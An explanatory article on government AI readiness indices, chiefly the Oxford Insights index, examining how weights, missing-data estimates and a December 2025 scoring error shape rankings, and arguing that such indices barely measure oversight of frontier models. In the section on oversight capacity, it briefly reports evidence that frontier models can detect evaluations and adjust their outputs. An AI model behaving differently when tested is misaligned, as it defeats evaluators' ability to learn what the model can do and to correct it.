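# Government AI readiness indices and what they miss about oversight

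## What is an AI readiness index, and what would oversight of frontier AI require?

A government AI readiness index is a score or ranking that compares how well prepared countries are to use, develop or govern artificial intelligence. Its makers collect data on each country, such as whether the government has an AI strategy or how many households have internet access, and combine them into a single number. The best-known example is the Government AI Readiness Index (the Oxford index) from Oxford Insights, a British consultancy. Its 2025 edition covered 195 countries. International organisations, universities and trade bodies publish competing indices.

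Governments also have the narrower task of examining frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, and acting on what they find. Whether a high readiness ranking means that a government is good at this depends on how the ranking is built and what examining a frontier model requires.

### From statistics to a rank

Most of these rankings are composite indices, which are single scores made by rescaling, weighting and adding up many separate statistics. Each statistic or yes/no finding that goes into the score is called an indicator. The standard manual is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators*, which the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and the European Commission's research centre published in 2008. An example with two invented countries, Avia and Borea, and three indicators is enough to show its main steps.

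The makers of an index start with a concept, such as how ready a government is to use AI in public services. The handbook's heading for this step is "What is badly defined is likely to be badly measured", and it advises them to work from what they want to measure, not from whatever data are available.

Then they pick three indicators: whether the country has a national AI strategy, how many broadband subscriptions it has per 100 residents, and what share of its civil servants have had training in AI. Each is a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for readiness, which is hard to measure. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a guide to comparing national AI competitiveness from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), shows how a proxy can mislead. Analysts may use AI job postings to gauge demand for AI skills, but some companies advertise jobs that they have no immediate plan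 to fill. GAO also points out that the existence of a national AI strategy gives no information about its effectiveness.

The makers must then deal with missing data. In Borea 12% of civil servants have had the training, but Avia publishes no figure. The makers could leave Avia out, drop the indicator or estimate the figure. They choose to estimate, and treat the 8% average for countries with similar incomes as if Avia had reported it. Missing data affects real rankings too. Miller and Stirling (2019), in *Government Artificial Intelligence Readiness Index 2019*, attribute China's 20th place that year largely to missing data.

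A "yes", a count and a percentage do not add up to anything, so the makers now move all three indicators to a common scale. A common method gives 0 to the lowest value that any country has and 100 to the highest, and places the rest in proportion:

score = 100 × (country's value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

Suppose broadband ranges from 0 to 50 subscriptions per 100 residents across the ranked countries, and training ranges from 0% to 20%. Avia's 25 subscriptions then become a score of 100 × 25 ÷ 50 = 50.

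| Indicator | Avia, raw | Borea, raw | Avia, 0–100 | Borea, 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National AI strategy | yes | no | 100 | 0 |
| Broadband subscriptions per 100 residents | 25 | 40 | 50 | 80 |
| Civil servants with AI training | 8% (estimate) | 12% | 40 | 60 |
| Average with equal weights | | | 63.3 | 46.7 |

The last decision is how much weight each indicator gets in the total. If each counts for a third, Avia scores 63.3 and ranks first, but if the strategy counts for 10% and the other two for 45% each, Borea leads by 63 to 50.5. Real indices usually group indicators into pillars, score each pillar, and then average the pillar scores. An indicator that is alone in its pillar therefore counts for much more than one of ten in another pillar, even when the makers give equal weight to every pillar and to every indicator within a pillar.

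Avia's strategy accounts for 33.3 of its 63.3 points, and the estimate for another 13.3. Borea could raise its score from 46.7 to 80 by publishing a strategy of any quality.

Averaging also produces compensation, in which a high score on one indicator makes up for a low score on another. Borea's broadband and training scores give it a middling total despite its zero for strategy. Index makers can prevent this by multiplying the scores together and taking the cube root, which would give Borea a total of zero, or by requiring a minimum score on every indicator, an option GAO also describes.

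Changing the formula cannot make an index measure something for which it has no indicator. The table would look the same if neither Avia nor Borea employed anyone who could test a frontier model. According to the OECD and European Commission handbook, composite indices can lead to bad policy when they ignore whatever is difficult to measure. This is a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures what people say it measures. The invented index might have fair construct validity for the use of AI in public services, but it would have close to none for oversight of frontier models.

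### Where the AI indices came from

AI indices date from the last weeks of 2017. Yoav Shoham, a computer scientist at Stanford University, conceived the AI Index, a collection of data on the state of the field. When Stanford News (2017) announced it on 30 November, Shoham complained that "we are flying blind in our discussions about artificial intelligence". The project was part of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on AI, according to MIT IDE, a digital economy research initiative whose director sat on the steering committee. In a late December paper, *Towards the AI Index*, Shoham (2017) argued that public debate about AI's effects on jobs, bias and wealth needed a factual basis.

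Stanford HAI's first AI Index report, *The 2017 AI Index Report* (2017), was about the field of AI, not governments. It covered conference attendance, venture capital, and how well computers could understand images or prove theorems. It also tried out an "AI Vibrancy Index" for the liveliness of the field as a whole. Stanford ranks countries in the Vibrancy Tool, which is separate from the annual report. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that compares 36 countries.

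Oxford Insights created its AI readiness index to assess how well placed national governments were to benefit from AI in their own operations and services, according to Miller and Stirling. The first edition ranked the members of the OECD, and IoT Tech News (2017) reported on 12 December 2017 that the UK had come first. The 2019 edition extended the ranking to 194 countries and territories.

*The State of the Art of Existing AI Indexes*, a 2025 survey by Puerta Pereira for the Portulans Institute, a research organisation, compares nine indices and sorts them by what they mainly measure. Four cover the development and adoption of AI: the Oxford index, Stanford's Vibrancy Tool, the International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index and the European Union's AI Watch Index. Two cover governance and responsibility: the Global Index on Responsible AI and the AI and Democratic Values Index. The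 other three cover some of both: Stanford's AI Index report, the Global AI Index from the British publisher Tortoise Media, and the Latin American AI Index.

Two of the nine, the AI Index report and AI Watch, give no overall score. That choice reflects a long-running dispute described in the OECD and European Commission handbook. Some statisticians think a summary number captures something real and gets policymakers' attention, while others would stop at a good set of indicators because they consider any weighting arbitrary.

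More indices have appeared since. In February 2026, the OECD published the OECD.AI Index, a composite index of national AI policy and capability. In September, WITSA (2026), an international federation of technology industry bodies, launched its own Global AI Index, which scores 105 economies on 83 indicators. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) rates 31 countries on their preparedness for the possibility of sentient AI.

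The survey's two categories are a sensible first sort, but an index in the governance category may not measure oversight. Puerta Pereira also lists the six areas that the indices most often measure, which range from research and talent to infrastructure and policy but do not include state testing of advanced models. Indices that do cover governance may record only that a measure exists. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026 (2026)* states that it does not directly assess whether the measures it counts achieve their aims.

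### Three meanings of "AI governance"

"AI governance" can refer to three different jobs. The first is governing the state's own use of AI, through rules for ministries that buy or build AI systems, a public register of those systems, training for officials, and audits. The second is regulating AI in the economy, where the government sets duties for companies that make or use AI and punishes breaches, for instance when a data-protection authority bans a chatbot. The third is scrutinising frontier models to find out what the most capable systems can do, and how they might fail or help someone do harm, preferably before the public can use them. An audit office, a consumer regulator and a team of machine-learning engineers do very different work, and a country can do one of these jobs well and another badly.

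*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, assesses 24 countries without scoring or ranking them. It has separate indicators for the state's own use of AI, for rules on AI, and for testing and auditing models. The indicator for the state's own use also covers the bodies and budgets for AI governance. Seven of the 24 countries had what the assessors call "relatively stable arrangements" on that indicator. More than half had them for laws, policies and ethical rules. Under 40% had them for adversarial testing, in which evaluators deliberately try to make a model misbehave, and for related kinds of evaluation and auditing.

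Even that last figure may overstate government testing. The assessors accept published tests by "domestic institutions", and their sources include companies' own safety reports, so a country could apparently reach the second-highest of five tiers because its AI companies publish test results, without any testing by the state. The figure may also understate government testing, because the assessors relied on public documents and would miss tests that governments keep secret.

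### Oversight capacity in five parts

Oversight capacity is a government's ability to get access to frontier models, test them competently and act on the results. The five parts below are a working definition with no official standing. They serve as a checklist for identifying which parts of oversight capacity the indicators in any index relate to.

1. **Legal power to demand information.** The government can require a developer to hand over test results, incident records and descriptions of its safeguards, and can penalise a refusal or a false answer.
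2. **Access to the models, including before release.** Evaluators can run the model themselves, early enough for a bad result to make a difference. For some tests they need it with its safeguards off, since safeguards can hide what a model is able to do.
3. **Staff able to test them.** The government employs, or can call on, people who know how to design a test and can tell a weak model from a badly run experiment.
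4. **Computing power and tools.** Long tests on many copies of a model use a lot of processor time. Evaluators who depend on the developer's machines can test only as much as the developer allows.
5. **A route from a finding to a decision.** Somebody with authority receives the result and can delay a release, attach conditions to it or order a withdrawal.

The parts overlap with a wider list in the research literature. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap (2026)* divides technical AI governance into six capacities: assessment, access, verification, security, operationalisation and monitoring the wider AI ecosystem. It argues that governments must build their own expertise and developers must provide access, without which oversight is merely theoretical.

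Access and legal power need separate entries in an index, as the British case shows. The UK's AI Security Institute is an AI safety or security institute, a public body that tests advanced models and researches their risks, usually without powers to regulate. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity (2026)*, it publishes its evaluations and maintains Inspect, an open-source testing platform, so it does well on staff and tools. Some developers have given it models before release, but they do so voluntarily and can stop at any time, and nobody has to tell Parliament or the public when a developer declines. An indicator that recorded only whether the institute exists would miss these strengths and limits.

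One objection to the third part is that it asks too much of governments. *Frontier AI Auditing (2026)* argues that most of them struggle to recruit and keep the necessary specialists or to match the industry's pace. It would give the main auditing job to private firms, as in financial auditing, while public authorities set and enforce the rules. The third part includes the words "or can call on" because this is a serious alternative. Governments would still need expertise of their own to tell a thorough audit from a box-ticking exercise.

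Most countries have no frontier developer on their territory, which complicates the first two parts. Their governments may have little chance of compelling a foreign company to act before it releases a model, and may do better to join other countries' tests. The World Internet Conference counts participation in joint evaluations as a separate indicator. Whether relying on a partner's capacity is enough depends on whether the partner shares its findings in time.

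Having all five parts in place makes an accurate finding more likely, but a government could still get a misleading result. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* cites evidence that frontier models can detect when they are being evaluated, with accuracy of up to 80%, and adjust their outputs.

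## What does the Oxford Insights Government AI Readiness Index measure?

The latest edition of the Oxford index listed on the Oxford Insights website on 27 October 2026 was the eighth, for 2025. In August, the company invited governments to submit evidence for the index. Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) give the 2025 edition's framework and scores in a January 2026 report, which replaced a December version that contained errors.

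### From public services to public benefit

Up to 2024, the index assessed how ready a government was to implement AI in public services. According to *Government AI Readiness 2022* (2023), the 2022 edition aimed to help governments prepare for this by having the skills, resources, frameworks and infrastructure to make good decisions about using AI. The index therefore assessed the state as a customer for AI. A tax office that wants a chatbot needs clean records, a budget and staff who can write a contract, but it doesn't need to know whether the model behind the chatbot could help someone attack a power grid.

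The 2025 edition has a new question: "To what extent can a government harness AI to benefit the public?" Iida and colleagues give several reasons for the change. Public services are only one way AI can benefit people, and a government may also develop AI itself or encourage its use in business and civil society. Good outcomes are also not inevitable. As more people use more capable systems for more important things, the problems grow in scale and severity, and governments have a part in reducing them. Finally, governments look to the index for recommendations on how to respond to AI, and a broader question serves them better.

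The point about harm brings the index closer to measuring oversight, because a government must learn something about AI's harms to reduce them. But the question is still about harnessing AI, and a country could do that very well by buying carefully from foreign companies and training its officials, without examining a frontier model.

That may be the right priority for most countries. In a note in the report, the chief executive of Oxford Insights expects a clearer division between "model makers", the handful of countries able to build cutting-edge AI, and "model takers", which manage its effects on their societies and economies. Nearly all of the 195 countries in the index are model takers, and most would probably score zero if the index graded them on testing models before release.

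Oxford Insights' business also helps to explain the emphasis. The company advises governments on technology and public services, and the projects on its website include work on AI capacity in Kenya's public sector and a comparison of AI adoption across British regulators. Its clients therefore have more use for a measure of how well governments adopt AI than for one of how well governments test it, though this doesn't show that any score is wrong.

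In September 2025, three months before the new edition came out, Puerta Pereira labelled the index as one of development and adoption. Two of the six new pillars, Governance and Resilience, could now justify a different label, depending on what they contain.

### How the 2025 edition differs from the 2024 edition

| | 2024 edition | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How ready are governments to implement AI in public services? | To what extent can a government harness AI to benefit the public? |
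| Countries | 188 | 195 |
| Pillars | 3 | 6 |
| Dimensions | 10 | 14 |
| Indicators | 40 | 69 |

The three pillars of the 2024 edition were Government, Technology Sector, and Data and Infrastructure. Each pillar contained dimensions, which are groups of related indicators. According to *Data Critique*, a project page at the University of California, Los Angeles, the makers averaged the indicators in each dimension, then the dimensions in each pillar, then the three pillars, with equal weights throughout. The 2025 total is not a simple average of its pillars.

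Iida and colleagues derive the six new pillars from a theory of change, a step-by-step account of how government action leads to public benefit. A government first needs Policy Capacity, which means a clear national vision for AI, resources to carry it out and cooperation with other countries. It uses that capacity to protect the public interest (Governance) and to secure computing power and data (AI Infrastructure). It can then use AI in its own work (Public Sector Adoption) and support the companies, researchers and civil society groups that build or use AI (Development and Diffusion). Resilience covers the social, economic and environmental disruption that follows, and new risks to national safety and security.

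The redesign makes changes in rank hard to interpret. China rose from 23rd to 8th between the two editions, Spain from 31st to 13th and Jamaica from 122nd to 99th. Iida and colleagues present these moves as progress and cite events such as Jamaica's new AI strategy. But the question, the pillars and most likely many of the indicators changed in the same year, so part of each move may come from the new method.

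Iida and colleagues do not list the 69 indicators in their report, and the full dataset is a separate download. The report alone therefore does not show how many indicators come from searches for government documents, how many come from other organisations' statistics, or whether any come from opinion surveys. The pillar definitions and regional chapters do include some of the findings behind the scores.

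### Policy Capacity and its ties

The scores for Policy Capacity come in clumps. Four countries have the maximum of 100, and their overall ranks run from 3rd to 52nd.

| Country | Overall rank | Policy Capacity | Governance | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 3 | 100 | 92.27 | 83.30 |
| Australia | 9 | 100 | 79.04 | 82.94 |
| Serbia | 40 | 100 | 78.64 | 44.42 |
| Egypt | 52 | 100 | 67.50 | 61.14 |
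| United States | 1 | 92.5 | 82.50 | 78.28 |
| China | 8 | 92.5 | 91.14 | 77.34 |
| Chile | 50 | 92.5 | 53.54 | 56.46 |

Canada and Denmark also score 92.5, and Israel, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Saudi Arabia and Spain score 92. Germany scores 84.5, the same as Iran and the Philippines. Switzerland, which ranks 26th overall, ties with Libya at 39.

The 195 countries have only 55 different scores for Policy Capacity, while ties are rare in AI Infrastructure. The lowest Policy Capacity scores rise in steps, from 0 to 4, 7.5, 8, 11.5 and 12. This pattern would be expected if Oxford Insights awarded points for a short list of yes/no or graded findings, such as whether a strategy exists and whether it has a budget.

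Despite its ties, this pillar separates governments that have barely started on AI policy from those that have done a good deal. Eighteen countries score zero and another 18 score 92 or more. But a country that meets every criterion can go no higher, and more countries are reaching that point as strategies spread. An indicator for having a strategy therefore separates fewer countries each year. Tashkent Times (2025) reported that Ghana, Nigeria, Sri Lanka, Uzbekistan and Zambia had all formalised their AI plans in the year of the 2024 edition. For 2025, Iida and colleagues count 29 countries in Sub-Saharan Africa with a strategy in place or under development.

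Iida and colleagues define the pillar as whether a government can "design and implement effective AI policies", which is more demanding than a checklist. Two cases suggest that the scores fall short of measuring this. New Zealand scores 92, half a point behind the United States, but it was the last OECD member without a national AI strategy and published its first in 2025, too recently for anyone to know whether it works. Türkiye scores 77, seven points more than Japan, although Iida and colleagues write that commitments in its national strategy from several years ago "remain unfulfilled". Türkiye may have lost points for that. If so, the penalty was small enough to leave it close to France, which scores 77.5.

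The pillar is even less informative about frontier models. A government could earn full marks for vision, resources and international cooperation with a plan to use AI in schools and on farms. The UK and Serbia both score 100, but those scores don't show whether either country can test a model.

### Governance

Under the Governance pillar, a government should have clear principles for developing and adopting AI while protecting rights. It should promote these principles through its own public-sector practices, support others in applying them, and provide "an adaptive environment for regulatory compliance". This definition covers the state's own use of AI and the regulation of AI in the economy, but does not mention scrutiny of frontier models.

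The regional chapters suggest that the researchers looked for ethics principles, among other things. In Sub-Saharan Africa, 14 countries are developing such principles and only Namibia has published guidelines. These findings are about documents. Published principles show that officials have thought about the subject and give citizens and companies something to hold them to, but they do not give anyone the power to demand a developer's test results.

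The index also credits both AI laws and "soft law", meaning guidance and voluntary programmes. Iida and colleagues regard both as possible routes to similar social goals. This is fair for an index covering 195 political systems, and it avoids penalising a country just for its style of regulation. Japan, which the report contrasts with countries that rely on enforced regulation, scores 80.46, and South Korea, whose AI law carries heavy fines, scores 90.73.

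For oversight, though, the difference between soft law and legislation matters. A company can ignore guidance with few consequences, but it has much less choice when a statute requires it to provide information and penalizes refusal. An index that gives credit for both may be a reasonable measure of whether a government has an AI policy but a poor measure of its power over a company that does not want to cooperate.

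Comparing European Union members gives a rough check on how much the pillar depends on rules for the most capable models. EU rules for general-purpose models, the category that includes ChatGPT, took effect in August 2025 and are the same for all 27 members. Yet the members' Governance scores run from 70.64 for Croatia to 94.57 for Ireland, the highest in the world. Iida and colleagues attribute Western Europe's strength in governance to EU legislation, and the shared rules may raise every member's score, but they cannot explain the 24-point spread. Those differences must come from something else, perhaps national practices and institutions. The table of countries also has no row for the EU itself, although the European Commission enforces the rules.

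The report comes closest to covering frontier oversight when it describes California's SB 53, a 2025 state law that requires developers of frontier models to monitor risks and be more transparent, with fines of up to $1 million. Iida and colleagues include the law among the year's developments in North America but do not connect it to any score. The United States has a lower Governance score than China, Portugal or Lithuania.

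Iida and colleagues credit Brazil with progress on "secure AI testing environments", meaning a regulatory sandbox that lets companies try out products under a regulator's supervision. Brazil selected three companies for its sandbox in October 2025. In the definition of Public Sector Adoption, testing means finding out whether AI can help solve a problem in government. Both are trials of useful applications, and neither involves an evaluator examining what a frontier model could do if someone misused it.

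The index's pillar definitions mention neither oversight nor redress, but second-hand accounts can make the index sound closer to measuring oversight than it is. CADE's *Oxford’s Government AI Readiness Index 2025 released*, a short summary on a digital policy site, describes readiness as including "mechanisms for oversight, redress, and public engagement". Even there, the context is governments' use of AI in public administration, where oversight means checking what an agency does with a system.

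### Resilience

The Resilience pillar is the most relevant to frontier models. Under Iida and colleagues' definition, a government should monitor and prepare for new threats to the country's safety and security as AI spreads. The pillar also covers jobs, social disruption and the environment, so a country's score combines its attention to dangerous capabilities with its handling of quite different problems.

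A country's Resilience score depends partly on its link to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, through which governments with such institutes cooperate. Iida and colleagues attribute the Pacific region's fifth place on Resilience to the network memberships and domestic institutes that they say Australia and New Zealand have. They note that the four highest-ranked countries in East Asia each belong to the network or have their own institute for monitoring AI risk.

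Kenya, the only member Oxford Insights counts in Sub-Saharan Africa, ranks 18th in the world on Resilience with a score of 70.74. It scores 13 points above Côte d'Ivoire, the next country in the region, and also above Canada and the Netherlands. It is unclear how much of this lead comes from membership, since Kenya may also have earned points for its 2025 strategy.

Membership is better evidence than a strategy because it usually implies that some official is responsible for thinking about AI safety and has contacts abroad. But joining a network requires much less capacity than testing a model, so an institute with two policy staff could belong alongside one with a large engineering laboratory.

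The regional text on Africa also reports that thirteen countries in Sub-Saharan Africa commit to monitoring AI risks in their national strategies, but only four set out a detailed method for assessing those risks. This distinction is useful because it goes beyond whether a strategy exists. However, both findings come from reading the strategies, which don't show whether anyone has carried out an assessment.

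### The index against the five parts of oversight capacity

Set against the five parts of oversight capacity, the known contents of the 2025 edition look like this.

| Part of oversight capacity | Closest known content | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Legal power to demand information | Principles and arrangements for compliance (Governance) | Policy instruments, including guidance as well as law |
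| Access to models, including before release | None | Nothing |
| Staff able to test them | Network membership or a national institute (Resilience); human capital (Development and Diffusion) | A membership or a body; the supply of skilled people in the country |
| Computing power and tools | Compute capacity (AI Infrastructure) | Capacity for developing and using AI |
| A route from a finding to a decision | Commitments to monitor risk and methods for assessing it, in national strategies | Documents |

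The entries on staff and computing power are the easiest to read too much into. A country with many AI specialists has more people to recruit as evaluators, but most of them may work for technology companies at salaries that no ministry can match. A national supercomputer could run safety evaluations, but the AI Infrastructure pillar concerns capacity that the government "and other actors" can rely on to develop and use AI, and its definition doesn't separately mention capacity for an evaluation team. The United States leads that pillar with 91.77, and private companies own much of the infrastructure behind that score.

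Access has no counterpart in the definitions or regional chapters, which describe no indicator for whether a government has obtained a frontier model before release, completed a test of one, or acted against a developer. The report does not list all 69 indicators, so one of them could touch on these things. There is little reason to expect it, because a government can satisfy every definition without ever dealing with a frontier developer.

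Oxford Insights built the index for a different purpose, so it would be unfair to call this gap a failure. But the gap matters when someone treats a high score on Governance or Resilience as evidence that a country has the most capable AI systems under control.

### What the authors acknowledge

Iida and colleagues acknowledge some of the index's limits. They call their framework normative, meaning that it reflects a view about what governments ought to consider, and accept that countries may take different paths to readiness. They say these paths are complex to measure and plan to refine their approach in 2026.

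Oxford Insights' most specific warning is about China, whose position "likely understates its true capabilities". It says a complete picture would probably place China above its ranking of 8th. It blames limited transparency about government initiatives, restricted access to data on where AI is in use, and a technology sector that operates largely apart from Western platforms and standards. It thinks the gap between China and the United States is almost certainly narrower than the ranking suggests, and that China may already lead in some areas.

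Judging by the pillar scores, the problem may be worst in Public Sector Adoption. China scores 49.02 on that pillar, the lowest in the top ten by almost 20 points and below the world average of 54. Uganda scores 70.84. This gap is more likely to come from missing evidence of the kind Iida and colleagues describe than from Chinese agencies using less AI than Ugandan ones. China ranks second in the world on Development and Diffusion, where published research makes activity easier to see from abroad.

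The warning applies to more than China. Any index that relies on what outside researchers can find will favour governments that publish a lot, especially in languages the researchers read. Oxford Insights has begun to address this by asking governments for evidence, reasoning that an index can measure only what its researchers can find. Submissions could fill gaps, especially for countries that do useful work without announcing it. They could also favour governments with the staff and motive to prepare a good submission, unless Oxford Insights checks what it receives and searches just as hard for evidence about those that send nothing.

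The difficulty is greater for frontier models because the relevant evidence is often confidential. A government that has tested an unreleased model may have promised the developer secrecy, or may have found a weakness it does not want to publicize. It could submit its institute's name and staff size, but not necessarily the test results that would show whether the institute does good work.

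## How much do weights, missing data and errors decide a country's rank?

Even with complete evidence on every government, a country's rank would depend on how Oxford Insights combined the six pillar scores. In the corrected report of January 2026, Iida and colleagues publish each country's rank and pillar scores but not the totals or weights, though readers can work out both from the published figures.

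### The weights in the 2025 edition

The weights below fit the published results. The UK's score shows how the sum works.

| Pillar | Weight | UK score | Points towards the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy Capacity | 10% | 100 | 10.00 |
| AI Infrastructure | 25% | 72.49 | 18.12 |
| Governance | 15% | 92.27 | 13.84 |
| Public Sector Adoption | 15% | 68.93 | 10.34 |
| Development and Diffusion | 25% | 68.46 | 17.12 |
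| Resilience | 10% | 83.30 | 8.33 |
| Total | 100% | | 77.75 |

These weights are inferred, but the published results leave little room for a different set. The weights reproduce the totals for India (66.55) and Türkiye (58.91) in The Astana Times' *South and Central Asia Steps Up AI Readiness*. With the December pillar scores, they also reproduce the 57.76 that Cruz (2025) reported for the Philippines in *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index*. They put the first 30 countries in the published order.

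The AI Infrastructure pillar and the Development and Diffusion pillar, which cover computing power, data, skills and industry, make up half of a country's total score. Governance and Resilience, the two pillars closest to oversight, together make up a quarter. A 20-point improvement in Resilience adds 2 points to the total, while the same improvement in AI Infrastructure adds 5. These weights are defensible for an index about harnessing AI, since a government can't do much of that without computers and people who know how to use them, but they suit a reader interested in oversight much less well.

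A pillar's influence on rank depends on both its weight and the spread of its scores. Among the countries ranked 2nd to 30th, AI Infrastructure scores run from 54 to 78, which can separate two countries' total scores by 6 points. Policy Capacity has less than half the weight, but its scores run from 39 to 100 in the same group, so it can also separate two countries by about 6 points.

Grouping can also give a single indicator a large share of the total. Oxford Insights' *Government AI Readiness Index 2023* (2023) used the same equal weights throughout as the 2024 edition, according to its annex. Having a national AI strategy was the only indicator in its dimension, which was one of four in its pillar, so it counted for a quarter of its pillar's one-third share, or 8.3% of the total. The number of AI research papers shared a dimension with four other indicators and counted for 2.2%.

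New Zealand had no AI strategy in 2023 and ranked 49th with a score of 60.18. Publishing even a thin one could have added as much as 8.3 points and lifted it to 25th. The 2025 weights probably reduce this effect, because a strategy is only part of Policy Capacity, which now counts for 10% of the total score.

The choice of scale can also act like a weight. For the 2023 edition, Oxford Insights put eight indicators with very uneven values on a logarithmic scale, including the number of AI "unicorns", private companies worth over $1 billion. On that scale, a country's first AI unicorn adds as much to its score as a rise from 127 to 255. This keeps the United States' high values from squeezing other countries' scores together, but it also shrinks a real lead.

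### What happens with equal weights

The simplest alternative is to count each pillar for a sixth. The table applies both sets of weights to the January pillar scores.

| Country | Published rank | Total with the inferred weights | Total with equal weights | Rank with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 88.37 | 87.68 | 1 |
| France | 2 | 80.81 | 82.96 | 2 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 77.75 | 80.91 | 3 |
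| Netherlands | 4 | 77.18 | 79.86 | 6 |
| South Korea | 5 | 76.89 | 80.46 | 4 |
| Germany | 6 | 76.78 | 78.58 | 8 |
| Singapore | 7 | 76.41 | 78.47 | 9 |
| China | 8 | 76.27 | 77.17 | 12 |
| Denmark | 11 | 74.75 | 80.04 | 5 |
| United Arab Emirates | 19 | 69.86 | 69.51 | 25 |
| Estonia | 21 | 69.56 | 75.05 | 14 |
| Switzerland | 26 | 66.95 | 65.39 | 38 |

When each pillar counts for a sixth of the score, the top three countries keep their ranks. Denmark climbs six places because it is strong on Governance and Resilience and weaker on the two pillars that normally carry the most weight. China has the opposite profile and drops four places. Switzerland's 39 for Policy Capacity lowers its overall score more than it does under the original weights.

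Equal weights are no more correct than the published ones. But Denmark's government is the same in both columns, so its move from 11th to 5th comes entirely from the change in formula.

Small changes have large effects on rank because the totals are so close together. Ranks 4 to 8 span 0.91 of a point. The 13 countries from Serbia (40th) to Egypt (52nd) are within 1.9 points of each other, and Greece, the Philippines and Iceland (42nd to 44th) are about 0.02 apart. An extra eight points on AI Infrastructure alone would move Egypt from 52nd to 40th.

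### Compensation between pillars

The weights determine how much a higher score in one area makes up for a lower score in another. One point of AI Infrastructure makes up for two and a half points of Resilience.

A country can compensate for a low score on one pillar with high scores on others. Singapore scores 92.50 on Public Sector Adoption and China 49.02, which lowers China's total by 6.5 points relative to Singapore's. China makes up almost all of that gap on the other five pillars, mostly on Development and Diffusion and on Governance, and its total is only 0.15 points lower. The United Arab Emirates scores 43.15 on Resilience and Austria 79.69, yet the UAE ranks one place above Austria, mainly because it scores higher on infrastructure and government use of AI.

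The effect is most striking for the United States. If it had scored zero on Resilience, its total would be 80.54 and it would still rank second. With zeros on both Resilience and Governance, it would rank 25th out of 195, just ahead of Switzerland. Its actual scores on those two pillars are respectable, but they don't explain its first place. On a simple average of the two, the United States ranks 14th and Denmark first.

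Whether compensation is acceptable depends on whether one strength can substitute for another. A lively private AI sector might partly substitute for a government's own digital services, but it's harder to see how more data centres could substitute for monitoring the risks of the models that run in them. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) says that anyone building an index should discuss whether to allow compensation at all.

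Multiplying the pillar scores limits how far a high score can make up for a low one, as it did for Avia and Borea. When the weights are unequal, the formula first raises each score to the power of its weight. Applying it to the 2025 scores widens Singapore's lead over China from 0.15 to 0.9 of a point and puts Austria ahead of the Emirates, 68.83 to 68.18. But the 18 countries that scored zero for Policy Capacity would all get a total of zero, as Borea did.

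### The December error

Oxford Insights released the 2025 edition in December 2025 with wrong scores and ranks. Iida and colleagues acknowledge the errors in a footnote to the January table, which they describe as updated and validated, but they don't give the cause. Oxford Insights deserves some credit for replacing the report within weeks and saying so. Some of the December figures are still available in news reports.

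| Country | December 2025 rank | January 2026 rank |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 2 | 3 |
| France | 3 | 2 |
| Germany | 5 | 6 |
| China | 6 | 8 |
| South Korea | 8 | 5 |
| Taiwan | 26 | 31 |
| Indonesia | 42 | 46 |
| Philippines | 49 | 43 |
| Viet Nam | 57 | 45 |

The error led to a false news story in South Korea. The Asia Business Daily's *Policy Leadership but Infrastructure Falls Short... Korea's AI Readiness Overtaken by China* (2025) reported that the country had fallen from 3rd to 8th and attributed the drop to its infrastructure, which ranked 17th. In the corrected table, South Korea ranks 5th overall, ahead of China, and 13th on infrastructure. The article was partly right about the cause, because infrastructure is still among the country's weaker pillars.

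Comparing the two sets of pillar scores shows where some of the changes came from. The Philippines gained 12.5 points on Governance, from 70.84 to 83.34, and smaller amounts on AI Infrastructure, Development and Diffusion, and Resilience. Its total rose by about 2.75 points. South Korea gained 4.84 on AI Infrastructure and 3.39 on Development and Diffusion but lost 2.28 on Resilience. Together, these three changes added a net 1.8 points to its total. Neither country's scores changed on Policy Capacity or Public Sector Adoption.

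These corrections are larger than the 0.91 points between 4th and 8th place. A country can also fall in rank even when its score rises. China's total rose from the 75.55 that Cruz reported to 76.27, but it fell two places because countries ranked near it gained more. Middle East AI News' *Egypt ranks first in Africa for government AI readiness* put Egypt 51st with 57.5 points. The January scores put it 52nd with about 59.1 points.

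### How missing data is filled in

Most countries lack a figure for at least a few indicators. Oxford Insights dealt with this in 2023 in three steps:

1. It ranked only countries that had values for more than half of the indicators.
2. It gave each missing value the average for the country's peer group, meaning countries in the same region and the same World Bank income group.
3. Where the peer group had no figures either, it left the value blank and calculated the score from whatever remained. This affected 11 countries, including the United States, Canada and North Korea.

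The 2024 edition used the same approach, as *Data Critique* summarises it. The January 2026 report does not describe the method for 2025.

The rule of one half is lenient. In 2023, estimates made up more than 40% of the data for 26 countries. Most were small or poor states, but the list included Taiwan, which ranked 19th that year. Taiwan is a developed country with its own statistics, though it is missing from many of the international datasets the index uses.

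Filling missing data with peer averages pushes a poorly documented country towards the middle of its group. A government that publishes little therefore scores too low if it does better than its peers and too high if it does worse. Nauru, a Pacific island with about 12,000 people, came 79th in 2023, ahead of Rwanda and Kenya. Its peers were probably Australia and New Zealand, the region's two rich countries. Oxford Insights left Nauru out in 2024 for lack of data and ranked it 160th in 2025. The new framework explains part of that fall, but changes in Nauru itself probably explain little of it.

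The 2025 ranking includes all seven countries that were left out in 2024. Either much more data about them appeared within a year, or the new indicators are easier to find data for, or the threshold for inclusion changed. Some of their scores look odd. On Development and Diffusion, the pillar for a mature AI sector and skilled people, North Korea scores 33.77, higher than Argentina (32.09) and Uruguay (31.19). Tuvalu, a tiny country, scores exactly 25, above Costa Rica. The most likely explanation is thin or estimated data. The January table doesn't mark which values are estimates, so a reader can't tell how much of a total rests on them.

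Data rarely go missing by chance. The OECD handbook gives the example of rich households that decline to report their income. Filling the gaps with the average of those who answered would make the country look poorer than it is. Governments may likewise leave data out because they have done nothing or because they want to hide what they have done, and no statistical test can show which. The handbook quotes the statisticians Dempster and Rubin, who called filling in data "both seductive and dangerous" because it can lull people into believing that the data are complete.

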